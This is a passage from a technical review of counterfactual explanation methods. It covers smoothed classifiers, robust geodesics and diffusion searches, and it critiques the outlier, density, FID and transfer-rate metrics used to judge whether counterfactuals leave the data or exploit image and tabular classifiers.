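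One of Zaher and colleagues' experiments suggests that the classifier causes much of the counterfactuals' departure from the data. They ran the latent search without a distance term on animal photographs, using an ordinary classifier and one trained to resist adversarial examples. A measure of how much the counterfactuals differed from real images of the target class was 39.7 with the ordinary classifier and 16.6 with the other. The counterfactuals from the second classifier still had visible flaws, such as irregular fur.

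Replacing the classifier doesn't help someone who has to explain the one already in use. Two recent methods therefore keep the classifier and change how the search responds to it.

### Smoothing the classifier

Bender and colleagues' Smooth Counterfactual Explorer trains a second network to imitate the classifier. This copy's training data include adversarial examples and blends of two images, and its design avoids abrupt changes in its output. The search follows the copy's gradients through the diffusion model, as in the steps above, but uses the original classifier to check the predicted class.

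Averaging shows why this can help. Suppose the score on the data line is x1, plus 0.8 inside the false positive strip around −0.7, which is 0.04 wide. Averaged over a window ten times as wide, the extra 0.8 adds only 0.08, so the smoothed score at −0.7 is −0.62 and the false boundary disappears. However, the search can still stop in the strip. Its path from −1 to 0 crosses the strip, and if a step lands inside, the original classifier will predict the target class. Requiring the copy to predict the target class too before stopping would prevent this.

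Bender and colleagues tested each part of the method on artificial images of a square against a plain background. Without smoothing, the search changed the predicted class of only 2% of the images, compared with 100% for the full method. This is good evidence that smoothing keeps the search from getting stuck, but the unsmoothed search produced too few results to show how well smoothing prevents adversarial examples. Without the diffusion model, the search succeeded for 48.5% of the images, and fewer of these results also changed the prediction of a second classifier.

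The method sometimes fails to find a counterfactual. It changed the prediction for 53% of a set of tissue images, compared with 93% for DiME. A smooth copy of the classifier may also leave out a narrow rule that the original uses, which matters to an auditor.

### Shortest paths under a robust metric

Zaher and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged but change how they measure the distance between images. They use a separate network trained on adversarial examples, so its inner layers respond weakly to meaningless changes and strongly to visible ones. Two images are close if they produce similar responses in these layers. The method then looks for a geodesic, a shortest path under this measure, from the input to the target class.

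It represents the path as a series of codes z₀ to z_T and minimizes

E = (T/2) · Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Here g is the image generator, hₖ is the response of layer k in the robust network, and wₖ keeps large layers from dominating. Because the differences are squared, one big jump counts more than several small steps.

1. Encode the input as z₀ and a real image of the target class as z_T. Place the other codes on a straight line between them.
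2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between for 200 steps to reduce E.
3. Release the far end and minimize ℓ + λE for another 300 steps, where ℓ is the prediction loss at the far end. Start with a λ of 10,000 and divide it by five every 50 steps.
4. At each of these intervals, cut the path at the point nearest the input that already has the target class. Add new codes between the remaining ones and continue.

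When Zaher and colleagues kept λ at 10,000 throughout, only 37% of the paths ended in the target class. Lowering λ step by step raised this to 95%.

They compared the method with four other latent searches on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Two of these searches, called Riemannian, correct each step for the way the generator stretches distances. One measures distances in pixels and the other in the features of the classifier being explained.

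| Method | Pixel distance | Difference from real images | Perceptual distance | Semantic margin | Class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Latent search without distance term | 1.49 | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Riemannian, pixels | 1.32 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 1.45 | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Robust geodesics | 1.14 | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

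The second and third columns of numbers are robust versions of two standard image measures, FID and LPIPS. Lower values are better for both. The semantic margin is positive if a counterfactual is closer to training images of the target class than to images of other classes, as measured by a second robust network.

REVISE had the smallest pixel distance and the highest success rate but the worst semantic margin, meaning its results looked least like the target class. Someone who judged the methods only by success rate and pixel distance would have chosen REVISE.

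The advantage of robust geodesics is large, but the comparison favors them in two ways. The measures on which they lead most clearly use robust networks, as the method does, although Zaher and colleagues used a different robust network for the margin. The method also starts with a real image of the target class at the far end of its path, while the others start from the input alone. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from this image. The choice of image matters little, though. With 15 different dog images for each cat, the resulting dogs differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs.

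The size of the margin is less certain, because Zaher and colleagues report 0.74 in their main comparison but 0.42 in a later test that appears to use the same settings. Even 0.42 is well above the figures for the other methods.

Generating one counterfactual takes 3.4 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, about twice as long as the plain latent search. Training the generator took around 140 hours per dataset. The robust network was trained on ordinary photographs, so its distance measure may not suit X-rays or other unusual images. Nobody has yet adapted the method to tabular data.

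### Requirements and typical failures

Every method below also needs the classifier's predictions. "Gradients" means that the usual version needs the classifier's gradients as well.

| Method | What else it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | Gradients, autoencoder | The result still looks like the original class |
| Class prototypes | Training data; encoder optional | Changes more than necessary |
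| FACE | Training data, density estimate | Finds no path, or only a distant example |
| Case-based methods | Training data | Combines real values that do not fit together |
| Artelt and Hammer's constraint | Training data, simple classifier | Breaks down with many features |
| DACE | Training data | Misjudges data that lie along a curve |
| ACE (adaptive sampling) | Data sample for the outlier filter | Gets no direction when all candidates are outliers |
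| REVISE | Gradients, variational autoencoder | The distance term pulls it toward adversarial examples |
| C-CHVAE | Variational autoencoder | Stops at the first change of class, even a false one |
| LAPACE | Autoencoder trained on predicted classes | Moves toward a typical case instead of a close one |
| Diffeomorphic counterfactuals | Gradients, invertible generative model | Drifts to unusual codes or far from the input |
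| PPCEF | Gradients, normalizing flow | Rejects many real examples if the threshold is high |
| DVCE, DiME, FastDiME | Gradients, diffusion model | Follows false boundaries among realistic images |
| ACE (diffusion) | Gradients, diffusion model | Makes changes too faint to see |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | Gradients of a trained copy, diffusion model | Finds nothing, or misses a narrow rule |
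| Robust geodesics | Gradients, image generator and encoder, robust network | Measures distance badly on unfamiliar kinds of image |

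## Measuring how often tabular counterfactuals fall outside the data

To measure how often its counterfactual method produces counterfactuals outside the training data, a lender needs a score for how unusual each one is and a cut-off beyond which it counts as a failure. Most published comparisons include scores, but few include a cut-off that anyone has checked against real people.

### What the common scores measure

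The simplest score is the distance from the counterfactual x' to the nearest training example of the target class y':

min ‖x' − a‖, over all training examples a of class y'

This distance can fail to show that a counterfactual has left the data. In the two-feature example, where the data lie along a line, the search from (−1, 0) ends at (−0.96, 0.19). If no training example has an x1 between −0.5 and 0.5, the nearest positive example is about 1.47 away. The point (−0.96, 0), which lies on the line, is 1.46 away from that example. Leaving the line therefore adds only about 0.01, and almost all of the distance comes from x1 being on the wrong side. The distance also doesn't account for how densely the examples are packed, although a gap of 0.2 is normal in a sparse region and suspicious in a crowded one.

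The local outlier factor (LOF) takes crowding into account. For a chosen number of neighbors k, the calculation has three steps:

1. The reachability distance from a to b is ‖a − b‖ or the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbor, whichever is larger.
2. The local density ρ(a) is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from a to its k nearest neighbors.
3. LOF(x') is the average of ρ(b) over the k nearest neighbors b of x', divided by ρ(x').

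A score of 2 means the neighbors' surroundings are about twice as dense as those of x'. The result depends on k, and a small cluster of faulty records can make a counterfactual beside it look normal. The score also jumps when the set of nearest neighbors changes, so a tiny change in x' can move the score across a cut-off. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining outliers, has to work around this discontinuity.

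A third approach estimates the probability density of the target class. A kernel density estimate places a bell curve of width h on each of the n training examples of that class and averages them. With d features, it is

p(x' | y') = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖x' − aᵢ‖²/(2h²)) / (2πh²)^(d/2)

The choice of h can determine the result. If we apply the formula to the two-feature data, with both classes together, the estimate at (−0.96, 0.19) is 63% of the estimate at the nearest point on the line when h is 0.2, but only about a ten-billionth of it when h is 0.02. A width that suits x1 hides the departure in x2, and in high dimensions there may be no width that suits every direction.

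A normalizing flow avoids this choice. If z is the noise code that the flow assigns to x', the log-density is

log p(x' | y') = log q(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x'|

Here q is the density of the noise, usually standard normal, and the determinant measures how much the flow stretches the space around x'. If x1 is standard normal, an ideal flow for the two-feature data only has to divide x2 by 0.02. The determinant is then 50, and its logarithm is 3.9. The log-density is 2.1 at the center of the data and −44.6 at the counterfactual.

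These log-densities mean little on their own because they depend on the units. Recording x2 in units a hundred times smaller would lower every log-density by 4.6. A flow also needs continuous values, so *CEL* first converts categories such as occupation into continuous numbers, which also affects the density.

A high density doesn't guarantee that a point resembles real data. With 64 independent, normally distributed features, a typical example has a log-density about 32 below that of the center. Almost no real example is near the center, because it would have to be close to average on all 64 features, but a counterfactual there would pass any test that only rejects low densities.

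### Why an average is not a failure rate

A method that gives every counterfactual an LOF of 1.5 has the same average as one that gives 95% of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 11. The first may have no failures, while the second fails in one case out of twenty.

Average log-density can even rank methods in the wrong order. Wielopolski and colleagues, who developed PPCEF, report both this average and the share of counterfactuals above a density cut-off. On Blobs, an artificial dataset with two features, a case-based method had a lower average (−35.5) than Artelt and Hammer's method (−3.5), but 27% of its counterfactuals were above the cut-off, compared with none of Artelt and Hammer's. A few extremely unlikely points probably pulled down the case-based average.

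The average LOF can become meaningless. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, PPCEF's counterfactuals for a logistic regression had an average LOF of about 65 million, even though all of them passed the density test. With a different classifier on the same data, the average was 1.08. Duplicate records are a likely cause of the high average. If more than k records are identical, the distances between them are zero, and common software adds a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero. The local density there is then ten billion, and a counterfactual 0.3 away gets an LOF of three billion. If only 2% of the counterfactuals had such scores, the average would be about 60 million.

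### Turning scores into a rate

Real examples provide the missing reference point. The procedure works with any of the scores:

1. Fit the score on training examples of the target class.
2. Apply it to held-out real examples of that class, which neither the score nor the classifier has used.
3. Set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of their scores. For a density, where low values are unusual, use the 5th percentile.
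4. Apply the same score to the valid counterfactuals and count those beyond the cut-off.

Suppose a lender generates 200 valid counterfactuals, and 46 of them (23%) lie beyond the cut-off. If they resembled real approved applicants, we would expect 10 (5%) to lie beyond it, so the excess is 18 percentage points. If some counterfactuals are far from the data and the rest resemble real applicants, about 38 are far away. The other eight are the 5% of the remaining 162 that we would expect to lie beyond the cut-off anyway.

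Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 23% runs from about 18% to 29%. If the cut-off comes from 200 held-out applicants, the share of all real applicants beyond it could be from about 2% to 8%. With fewer than 20 held-out examples, the 95th percentile can hardly be estimated at all.

Reusing the training examples in step 2 saves data but makes the cut-off too strict. Each training example is its own nearest neighbor unless the software excludes it, and a flow that overfits gives its training examples higher densities than new ones.

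An excess also does not prove that the classifier behaves arbitrarily there, because searches for the smallest change end near the decision boundary, where real examples of the target class may be scarce. In the two-feature example with a gap between the classes, even the ideal counterfactual just past (0, 0) lies beyond the cut-off. The lender can repeat the calculation using only held-out applicants whose predicted probabilities are similar to the counterfactuals'. If the excess disappears, the counterfactuals are no more unusual than real borderline cases.

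The lender should also report how many inputs received no valid counterfactual. A method that fails on difficult cases may look realistic because its counterfactuals are only for the easy ones. In *CEL*'s comparison, T-CREx, which finds rules for groups of people, produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE but rarely succeeded.

### Outlier tests with one neighbor

In the paper that introduced C-CHVAE, Pawelczyk and colleagues asked for counterfactuals that are both connected and "proximate", meaning that they are not local outliers.

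Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, took their outlier test from that paper. It uses the ratio that Laugel and colleagues calculated for the iris flowers:

‖x' − a₀‖ / ‖a₀ − a₁‖

Here a₀ is the nearest correctly classified training example of the target class, and a₁ is a₀'s own nearest neighbor in that class. With k = 1, LOF equals this ratio or 1, whichever is larger. Slack and colleagues count a counterfactual as an outlier if the ratio is above 1.

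That cut-off would also flag many real people. For a new real example, the ratio is below 1 only if a₀ is closer to it than to any other example, so the two must be each other's nearest neighbors. In a large sample from a smooth distribution, this happens with probability two thirds with one feature and about 62% with two, and the probability approaches one half as the number of features grows. The test would therefore label between a third and a half of new real examples as outliers, so a method with an outlier rate of 45% might produce outliers no more often than real data does.

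Slack and colleagues used the test to check whether manipulating a model made its counterfactuals unrealistic. They trained neural networks that appeared to require equally large changes from two groups of people, but required much smaller changes from one group if its data were first altered slightly. The data were 99 numerical features of US communities, with violent crime as the outcome, and seven numerical features from German Credit. They searched for counterfactuals with Wachter's method, a sparse version of it, a prototype method and DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals at once.

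Their charts show the fewest outliers for the manipulated networks after the slight alteration. Without the alteration, the evidence is less clear, because the main text calls the manipulated networks' counterfactuals more realistic than the normal network's, while the chart's caption calls them slightly less realistic. The comparison between networks is still useful, since the same strict test is used for all of them. But without the outlier rate for real communities, the bars don't show how often any of the searches left the data.

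*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) introduced a library that made it easier to run many methods on the same data. Its yNN score is the share of a counterfactual's nearest training examples that the classifier assigns to the same class as the counterfactual. This score would detect the failure in the two-feature example, where the neighbors of (−0.96, 0.19) are all negative, and even the version with a weight of 20, where the counterfactual is only 2.5 standard deviations off the line. But it doesn't measure how far away the neighbors are. The point (1, 3) is 150 standard deviations off the line and still gets a perfect score, because the nearest examples are positive.

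Guidotti's benchmark *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (2022) has influenced later studies, including Wielopolski's, which uses its description of plausibility. The benchmark measures implausibility as the average distance from each counterfactual to its nearest known example. A method that returns real records therefore gets a perfect score of zero, even if those records are very different from the applicant. For methods that create new inputs, the average has the problems described above, and the benchmark gives no value for real examples to compare it with.

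### Rates based on a density cut-off

The comparison by Wielopolski and colleagues comes closer to measuring a failure rate. Their cut-off is a median, so about half of real examples should pass. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that passed when the classifier was a logistic regression.

| Data | Wachter's search | CEM | Class prototypes | Case-based | Artelt and Hammer | PPCEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
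| Moons | 11% | 14% | 9% | 10% | 8% | 100% |
| Law | 39% | 26% | 49% | 49% | 40% | 100% |
| Audit | 2% | 0% | 2% | 79% | 0% | 99% |
| HELOC | 0% | 7% | 29% | 54% | None found | 100% |
| Blobs | 4% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 0% | 100% |
| Digits | 8% | 1% | 11% | 18% | 4% | 100% |
| Wine | 1% | 0% | 1% | 37% | 1% | 100% |

All seven datasets contain only numerical features, from two in Moons to 64 in Digits. On every dataset, fewer than the expected 50% of counterfactuals from Wachter's search passed, with 39% passing on Law and 0% on HELOC. The results were similar with more complex classifiers. With a neural network, 0% passed on both HELOC and Digits, and with an ensemble of neural decision trees, 10% passed on HELOC and 16% on Digits.

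A counterfactual that fails this test may still be within the data, since half of all real examples fail it too. A method's failure rate can exceed that of real data by at most 50 percentage points, so a method whose counterfactuals are all slightly less common than the median gets the same score as one whose counterfactuals are all absurd. On HELOC, the mean log-density was −15 for Wachter's search and 28 for the case-based method, whose pass rate was close to that of real data. This suggests that many of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search were well outside the data, but we would need a 5th-percentile cut-off to know how many.

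PPCEF's near-perfect results are partly due to the test, which uses the same cut-off and the same kind of density model as the search. A pass rate of 100% therefore mainly shows that the optimization worked. If the flow gives some unrealistic points too high a density, PPCEF may return those points, and they will still pass the test.

Scores that PPCEF does not optimize support a weaker version of the result. Its average LOF was between 1.01 and 1.12 on five of the datasets, compared with 1.20 to 2.24 for Wachter's search. On the other two, Audit and HELOC, the averages were in the tens of millions. Wielopolski and colleagues also used an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits separate a point from the rest of the data, and it rated PPCEF's counterfactuals as normal on average for all seven datasets. PPCEF therefore seems to stay closer to the data than Wachter's search, but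 the gap between 100% and 0% on HELOC exaggerates the difference.

### The 2026 comparison in CEL

*CEL*, from July 2026, covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression. It trains a logistic regression and a neural network for each classification dataset and divides the data into five parts, using each in turn for testing. It then fits a flow to the training data, using the classifier's predictions as labels. Applicants whom the classifier wrongly approves therefore count as members of the target class, as they do with class prototypes.

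The main classification chart compares seven methods on seven datasets. PPCEF and C-CHVAE had high log-densities and nearly always changed the class. CADEX, a gradient search based on constrained adversarial examples, stayed closest to the original inputs but had lower densities, as did DiCE. This is what we would expect if small changes tend to leave the data. SACE, a case-based method, made much larger changes. According to the paper's conclusion, SACE stayed closest to the data manifold, but PPCEF and C-CHVAE are singled out in the discussion of log-density, so the best method depends on the score used.

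In the conclusion, close counterfactuals from Wachter's search, like those from CADEX, are also described as ones that may fall in low-density regions. The main classification chart omits Wachter's search, so the claim about it rests on results elsewhere. The chart shows log-densities as box plots and does not show how many counterfactuals were less likely than nearly all real examples. "May fall" is a fair description, but it does not establish a failure rate.

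The regression results don't follow the pattern. The task was to raise a predicted number by 20% of its range, and the main comparison used three datasets. Counterfactuals from Wachter's search had an average log-density of 8.50, well above the average for CEARM, a method designed for regression that uses Bayesian optimization. Both methods missed the target value by about 0.1 on average, but Wachter's search took 7.4 seconds and CEARM took 69.5.

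One possible reason is that a moderate rise in a prediction doesn't require crossing a sparsely populated boundary between two classes. Another is that CEARM is a weak comparison, because it doesn't optimize density either. Wachter's search, with a log-density of 8.50, did better than CEARM, but we would need the log-densities of real examples to tell whether its counterfactuals were typical of the data.

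The *CEL* software can supply these reference values, because it calculates log-density, LOF and isolation-forest scores for real test data as well as for counterfactuals. Its example code sets the density cut-off at the 25th percentile of the test data. Calculating the rate described above requires changing this to the 5th percentile and keeping only examples of the target class. The example also uses the same cut-off for PPCEF's search and for the evaluation. The test would be fairer if the evaluation used a second flow fitted to separate data.

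### When a method sets its own test

Like PPCEF, Guerrero and Rojas's sampling method ACE has an advantage in its own evaluation. ACE uses LOF to discard outliers, and Guerrero and Rojas then compare it with other methods using a LOF-based affinity score. This score should equal exp(1 − LOF) when LOF has its usual sign, so an ordinary point scores 1 and an outlier scores near 0.

Growing Spheres, which uses no training data, did surprisingly well on some datasets. Its affinity was about 1.0 on German Credit, Nursery and a survey of contraceptive choices, but only 0.17 on KC2, a software-defect dataset. Guerrero and Rojas obtained these values by explaining the same two inputs 100 times each, so they measure the method's consistency on those inputs rather than its performance across a dataset. Nursery is also an unusually easy test, because its 12,960 records contain every possible combination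 of its eight categorical features. Any counterfactual with permitted values therefore matches a real record.

The scores for BayCon, another competitor, look wrong. Its average affinity never exceeds 0.37 on any dataset, and on Nursery it is 0.37. This is 1/e, the score an ordinary point would get if the calculation used exp(−LOF) instead of exp(1 − LOF). Guerrero and Rojas conclude that BayCon's counterfactuals for the Blood data are less plausible than ACE's because their affinity is 0.32, compared with 0.85. If the missing 1 is the explanation, BayCon's true value is 0.87, and the difference disappears. On German Credit, the same correction raises BayCon from 0.23 to 0.63, still well below ACE's 0.94.

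In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) tested their method, DANCE, on 140 datasets, far more than the other studies used. DANCE learns a network of linear relationships between features, for example that one usually falls when another rises. Its plausibility score is the average squared difference between each feature's value and the value predicted from related features. DANCE had the best average rank among eight methods on this score, as expected, since it minimizes the score during its search. On some datasets it scored worse than LUX, which only returns real records.

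Wachter's search ranked low on plausibility and high on diversity. The large number of datasets makes this pattern more convincing than a result from three or four, but ranks don't measure how often a method produces unrealistic counterfactuals. One of the eight methods would rank last even if all of them produced realistic counterfactuals, and that same method could rank first if compared with worse ones.

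### Which figures can be compared

Within one study, the methods are usually tested with the same data, classifier and score, so comparing them is reasonable as long as none of them optimizes that score. Between studies, even small differences in setup matter. Furman and colleagues, most of whom also worked on PPCEF, used four of PPCEF's datasets and the same kind of test, but with their lower, first-quartile cut-off. The table compares the two studies' results for a Wachter-style search on a logistic regression.

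| Data | Passed the median cut-off (expected: 50%) | Passed the first-quartile cut-off (expected: 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 11% | 8% |
| Law | 39% | 78% |
| Blobs | 4% | 0% |
| Wine | 1% | 8% |

On Moons and Blobs, fewer counterfactuals passed the easier test. This would be impossible if both studies had tested the same counterfactuals with the same density model, because any point above the median is also above the first quartile. The searches clearly differed. Furman and colleagues used their own version, a gradient search, which on Moons found counterfactuals at an average Euclidean distance of 0.30, compared with 0.36 in the earlier study.

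The Law data, which describe law students with three features, show how much this can matter. Furman and colleagues found no excess of unusual counterfactuals there. The pass rate was 78% with a logistic regression and 84% with a neural network, above the expected 75%. In the earlier study, Wachter's search fell 11 points short, but its counterfactuals were also further from the original inputs than PPCEF's (0.35 compared with 0.23). If the search had found the smallest change, its counterfactuals could not have been further away than PPCEF's, which have to meet an additional condition. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the search stopping in the wrong place. On Law, the smallest change probably stays in the data because many students of both classes have similar values near the boundary.

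On Moons, Blobs and Wine, both studies found that far fewer counterfactuals than real examples passed, although the later study's Wine figures come from only about 12 counterfactuals in each of five test sets. These results suggest that Wachter-style searches often land in unusually sparse regions on these datasets. The results vary too much between datasets to support a single failure rate for the method. In the later study, the excess ranges from 75 points on Blobs to slightly below zero on Law.

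Other figures can't be converted to a comparable measure. Average log-densities can't be compared across datasets, because the units and the number of features differ. Slack and colleagues' outlier percentages would be comparable with these pass rates only if the study had also scored held-out communities and borrowers. Laugel's rates of justified counterfactuals measure connection, which is a separate property.

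## Measuring how often image counterfactuals exploit the classifier

A counterfactual exploits an image classifier if the predicted class changes but the picture still doesn't look like the target class. People can usually see this, but a study may produce thousands of images, so researchers mostly rely on automatic metrics. Several of these metrics give good scores to counterfactuals that exploit the classifier, so a published failure rate depends on the metric as well as on the counterfactual method.

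### Why pixel distance favors invisible changes

The simplest score is the distance between the original image and the counterfactual. Suppose one method changes each of a digit's 784 pixels by 1% of the brightness range, and another turns 20 black pixels white. The Euclidean distance is 0.28 for the first change, which is practically invisible, and 4.5 for the second, which can turn a 4 into a 9 by closing the gap at the top.

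The faint change also moves the classifier's score further per unit of Euclidean distance. If a linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of 1 or −1, and every pixel changes in the helpful direction, the faint change moves the score by 28 per unit of distance and the other change moves it by 4.5. A search for the smallest Euclidean change will therefore spread the change thinly over many pixels, and a study that ranks methods by distance will put that search near the top.

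*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) compares two counterfactuals for a handwritten 7 whose target class is 9. One still looks like a 7 and the other looks like a 9, but the first is only about a tenth as far from the original image, so a small distance doesn't show that a counterfactual resembles its target class. LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a neural network's responses to patches of the original and the counterfactual, corresponds better to human vision, but an unchanged image still gets the best possible value.

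### IM1, IM2 and the Fréchet Inception Distance

IM1 is the ratio of reconstruction errors that Van Looveren and Klaise used to test their class prototypes. With AE_t for the target-class autoencoder and AE_o for the original-class one, it is

IM1(x') = ‖x' − AE_t(x')‖² / (‖x' − AE_o(x')‖² + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Lower IM1 values are better. The ratio works best when the two classes look different. Photographs of faces with and without makeup share almost everything, so both autoencoders will fail to reconstruct the same details of hair and background. If these shared details contribute 100 units of error and the makeup contributes at most 2, IM1 can only vary between about 0.98 and 1.02.

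Some classes are also easier to reconstruct than others. Hvilshøj and colleagues turned a 1 into a 7 and into a 0. The two results looked about equally realistic, but the 7's IM1 was half the 0's. They suggest that images with more white pixels produce larger errors.

IM2 compares AE_t with an autoencoder trained on all classes, AE:

IM2(x') = ‖AE_t(x') − AE(x')‖² / (‖x'‖₁ + ε)

A low IM2 should mean that the image fits both the target class and the data as a whole. But an almost completely black image got a lower IM2 than a legible 8, presumably because it contains so little to reconstruct. The denominator also depends on how the software encodes black. If black is 0, the pixel values of a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100. If black is −0.5 and white is 0.5, the absolute values add up to more than 350, which by itself makes IM2 over three times smaller.

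The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both through a network, usually one called Inception, and calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's responses to each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. Many studies compare the counterfactuals with the original images, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score of zero. FID also doesn't depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a generator that produced good photographs unrelated to the inputs would also score well.

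Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, calculated FID from 64 network features for groups of 50 images. A covariance estimated from 50 images can describe variation in at most 49 directions, so each group's FID also depends partly on how many images it contains.

### The transfer test

The transfer test asks a second classifier about the counterfactuals that fooled or convinced the first:

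transfer rate = flips that the second classifier also assigns to the target class / all flips

The idea is that very small adversarial changes tend to depend on the weights of one particular network. In the two-feature example, the classifier x1 + 5·x2 accepts a counterfactual just beyond (−0.96, 0.19), where the true class is still negative. A second training run might give x2 a weight of 1. That classifier gives the point a score of −0.77 and rejects it, so the test detects the failure. If the second run gives x2 a weight of 8 instead, the score is 0.58 and the counterfactual passes the test.

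Experiments by Crawford and colleagues showed that larger adversarial changes are more likely to pass the test, so it is most useful for the smallest changes.

A counterfactual can also fail the transfer test without exploiting the classifier. Two good classifiers may disagree about an image of a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a search that stops at a probability of 51% produces many such images. If 70% of counterfactuals transfer, some of the other 30% may therefore be ambiguous rather than adversarial.

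The result also depends on how the second classifier learned. It may learn from the original labels or, in distillation, from the first classifier's outputs. A distilled copy is likely to share the first classifier's mistakes. If the first classifier recognizes tumors by the color of the stain, the copy probably does too, and both will accept a tissue image in which only the stain has changed.

Studies also define the rate differently. Hvilshøj and colleagues and the Bender studies discussed below count only counterfactuals that changed the first classifier's prediction. Väth and colleagues use a committee of other classifiers and define an "oracle score" as the share of all outputs on which the committee and the first classifier agree. That share includes images that both still assign to the original class, so a method that left every image unchanged could score very well. Their second measure,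 the share of all outputs that the committee assigns to the target class, avoids this problem.

### How the scores contradicted each other

Hvilshøj and colleagues calculated these scores for Wachter's gradient search, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search, and their own generative method. They used default settings for the first two. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, the task was to add or remove makeup. On MNIST, they calculated the scores twice for the same counterfactuals, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once from 0 to 1, and trained new evaluation networks each time.

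| Data and score | Gradient search | Prototype search | Generative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, pixel distance | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| CelebA-HQ, IM1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| CelebA-HQ, IM2 × 100 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| CelebA-HQ, FID | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| CelebA-HQ, transfer rate | 83% | 33% | 90% |
| MNIST (−0.5 to 0.5), IM1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| MNIST (−0.5 to 0.5), FID | 50 | 308 | 91 |
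| MNIST (−0.5 to 0.5), transfer rate | 73% | 38% | 93% |
| MNIST (0 to 1), IM1 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| MNIST (0 to 1), FID | 25 | 174 | 38 |
| MNIST (0 to 1), transfer rate | 48% | 39% | 92% |

On the faces, the gradient search scores best on pixel distance, IM1 and IM2, although the IM1 values are almost equal. The generative method scores best on FID and the transfer test, which matches how the images looked to Hvilshøj and colleagues. On MNIST, the gradient search scores best on FID, although they found its digits harder to recognize. They calculated FID with a small network of the same design as the classifier instead of Inception, so standard FID might give different results.

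The transfer test was also inconclusive. A second classifier agreed with the first on 83% of the gradient search's faces, even though Hvilshøj and colleagues describe the changes as tiny and adversarial. Both classifiers had the same design and differed in their random starting weights, which may have helped these changes carry over. A minimum rate must also be subtracted, because if the second classifier already gets 10% of the original faces wrong, it will agree with about 10% of flips on a two-class task even if it does not respond to the changes.

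The gradient search's transfer rate on MNIST fell from 73% to 48% on the same counterfactuals when only the input scaling and the retrained second classifier differed. The published 95% confidence intervals are about one percentage point either way because they account for the choice of test images but not the choice of second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the evaluation with ten differently initialized networks, the differences between methods were statistically significant, but all ten networks had the same design.

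The generative method's lead is hard to interpret because the method explained a different classifier, an invertible network that both classifies and generates images. The other two methods explained an ordinary convolutional network. The generative method's counterfactuals may have transferred better because its classifier was harder to exploit. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say they aimed to test the scores, not to choose the best method. Of the two methods that explained the same network, the prototype search had a far lower transfer rate on the faces than the gradient search, although its penalties should have made its counterfactuals more realistic.

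They also proposed the Label Variation Score, which shows which attributes a counterfactual has changed. It uses a separate classifier for each labeled attribute and measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the original and the counterfactual. Adding makeup should affect the predictions for makeup and lipstick but not those for smiling. To test the score, they randomly assigned labels to images of digits and encoded each label in ten pixels at the top left. The generative method left the digits unchanged, while the gradient and prototype searches altered them. The score covers only labeled attributes, and it does not show whether a needless change comes from the search or from the reliance of the classifier being explained on that attribute.

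### Transfer rates for diffusion methods

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent comparison. It covers the diffusion methods DiME, FastDiME and ACE, and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which follows a smoothed copy of the classifier. The tasks were to recognize the brightness of a square, blond hair in CelebA portraits, and tumors in tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset. The second classifier was distilled from the first and had different starting weights.

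| Data | Method | Runs | Transfer rate among flips | Share of all images with a flip that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | DiME | 4 | 32.7% | 8.0% |
| Square | FastDiME | 4 | 41.1% | 6.9% |
| Square | ACE | 4 | 58.4% | 1.2% |
| Square | SCE | 4 | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| CelebA-Blond | DiME | 1 | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| CelebA-Blond | FastDiME | 4 | 28.5% | 8.4% |
| CelebA-Blond | ACE | 1 | 32.7% | 25.0% |
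| CelebA-Blond | SCE | 1 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Camelyon17 | DiME | 1 | 53.2% | 49.5% |
| Camelyon17 | FastDiME | 4 | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 1 | 33.6% | 19.0% |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 1 | 78.9% | 43.0% |

For DiME, FastDiME and ACE, between 42% and 80% of the flips did not transfer to the copy. A transfer rate means little when a method flips few predictions, as the last column shows for ACE on Square. ACE has the second-highest transfer rate there, but dividing 1.2 by 58.4 suggests that it changed the prediction for only about 2% of the images. In the 2025 study by Bender and colleagues, all of ACE's flips on Square transferred, but it flipped only 3.4% of the images.

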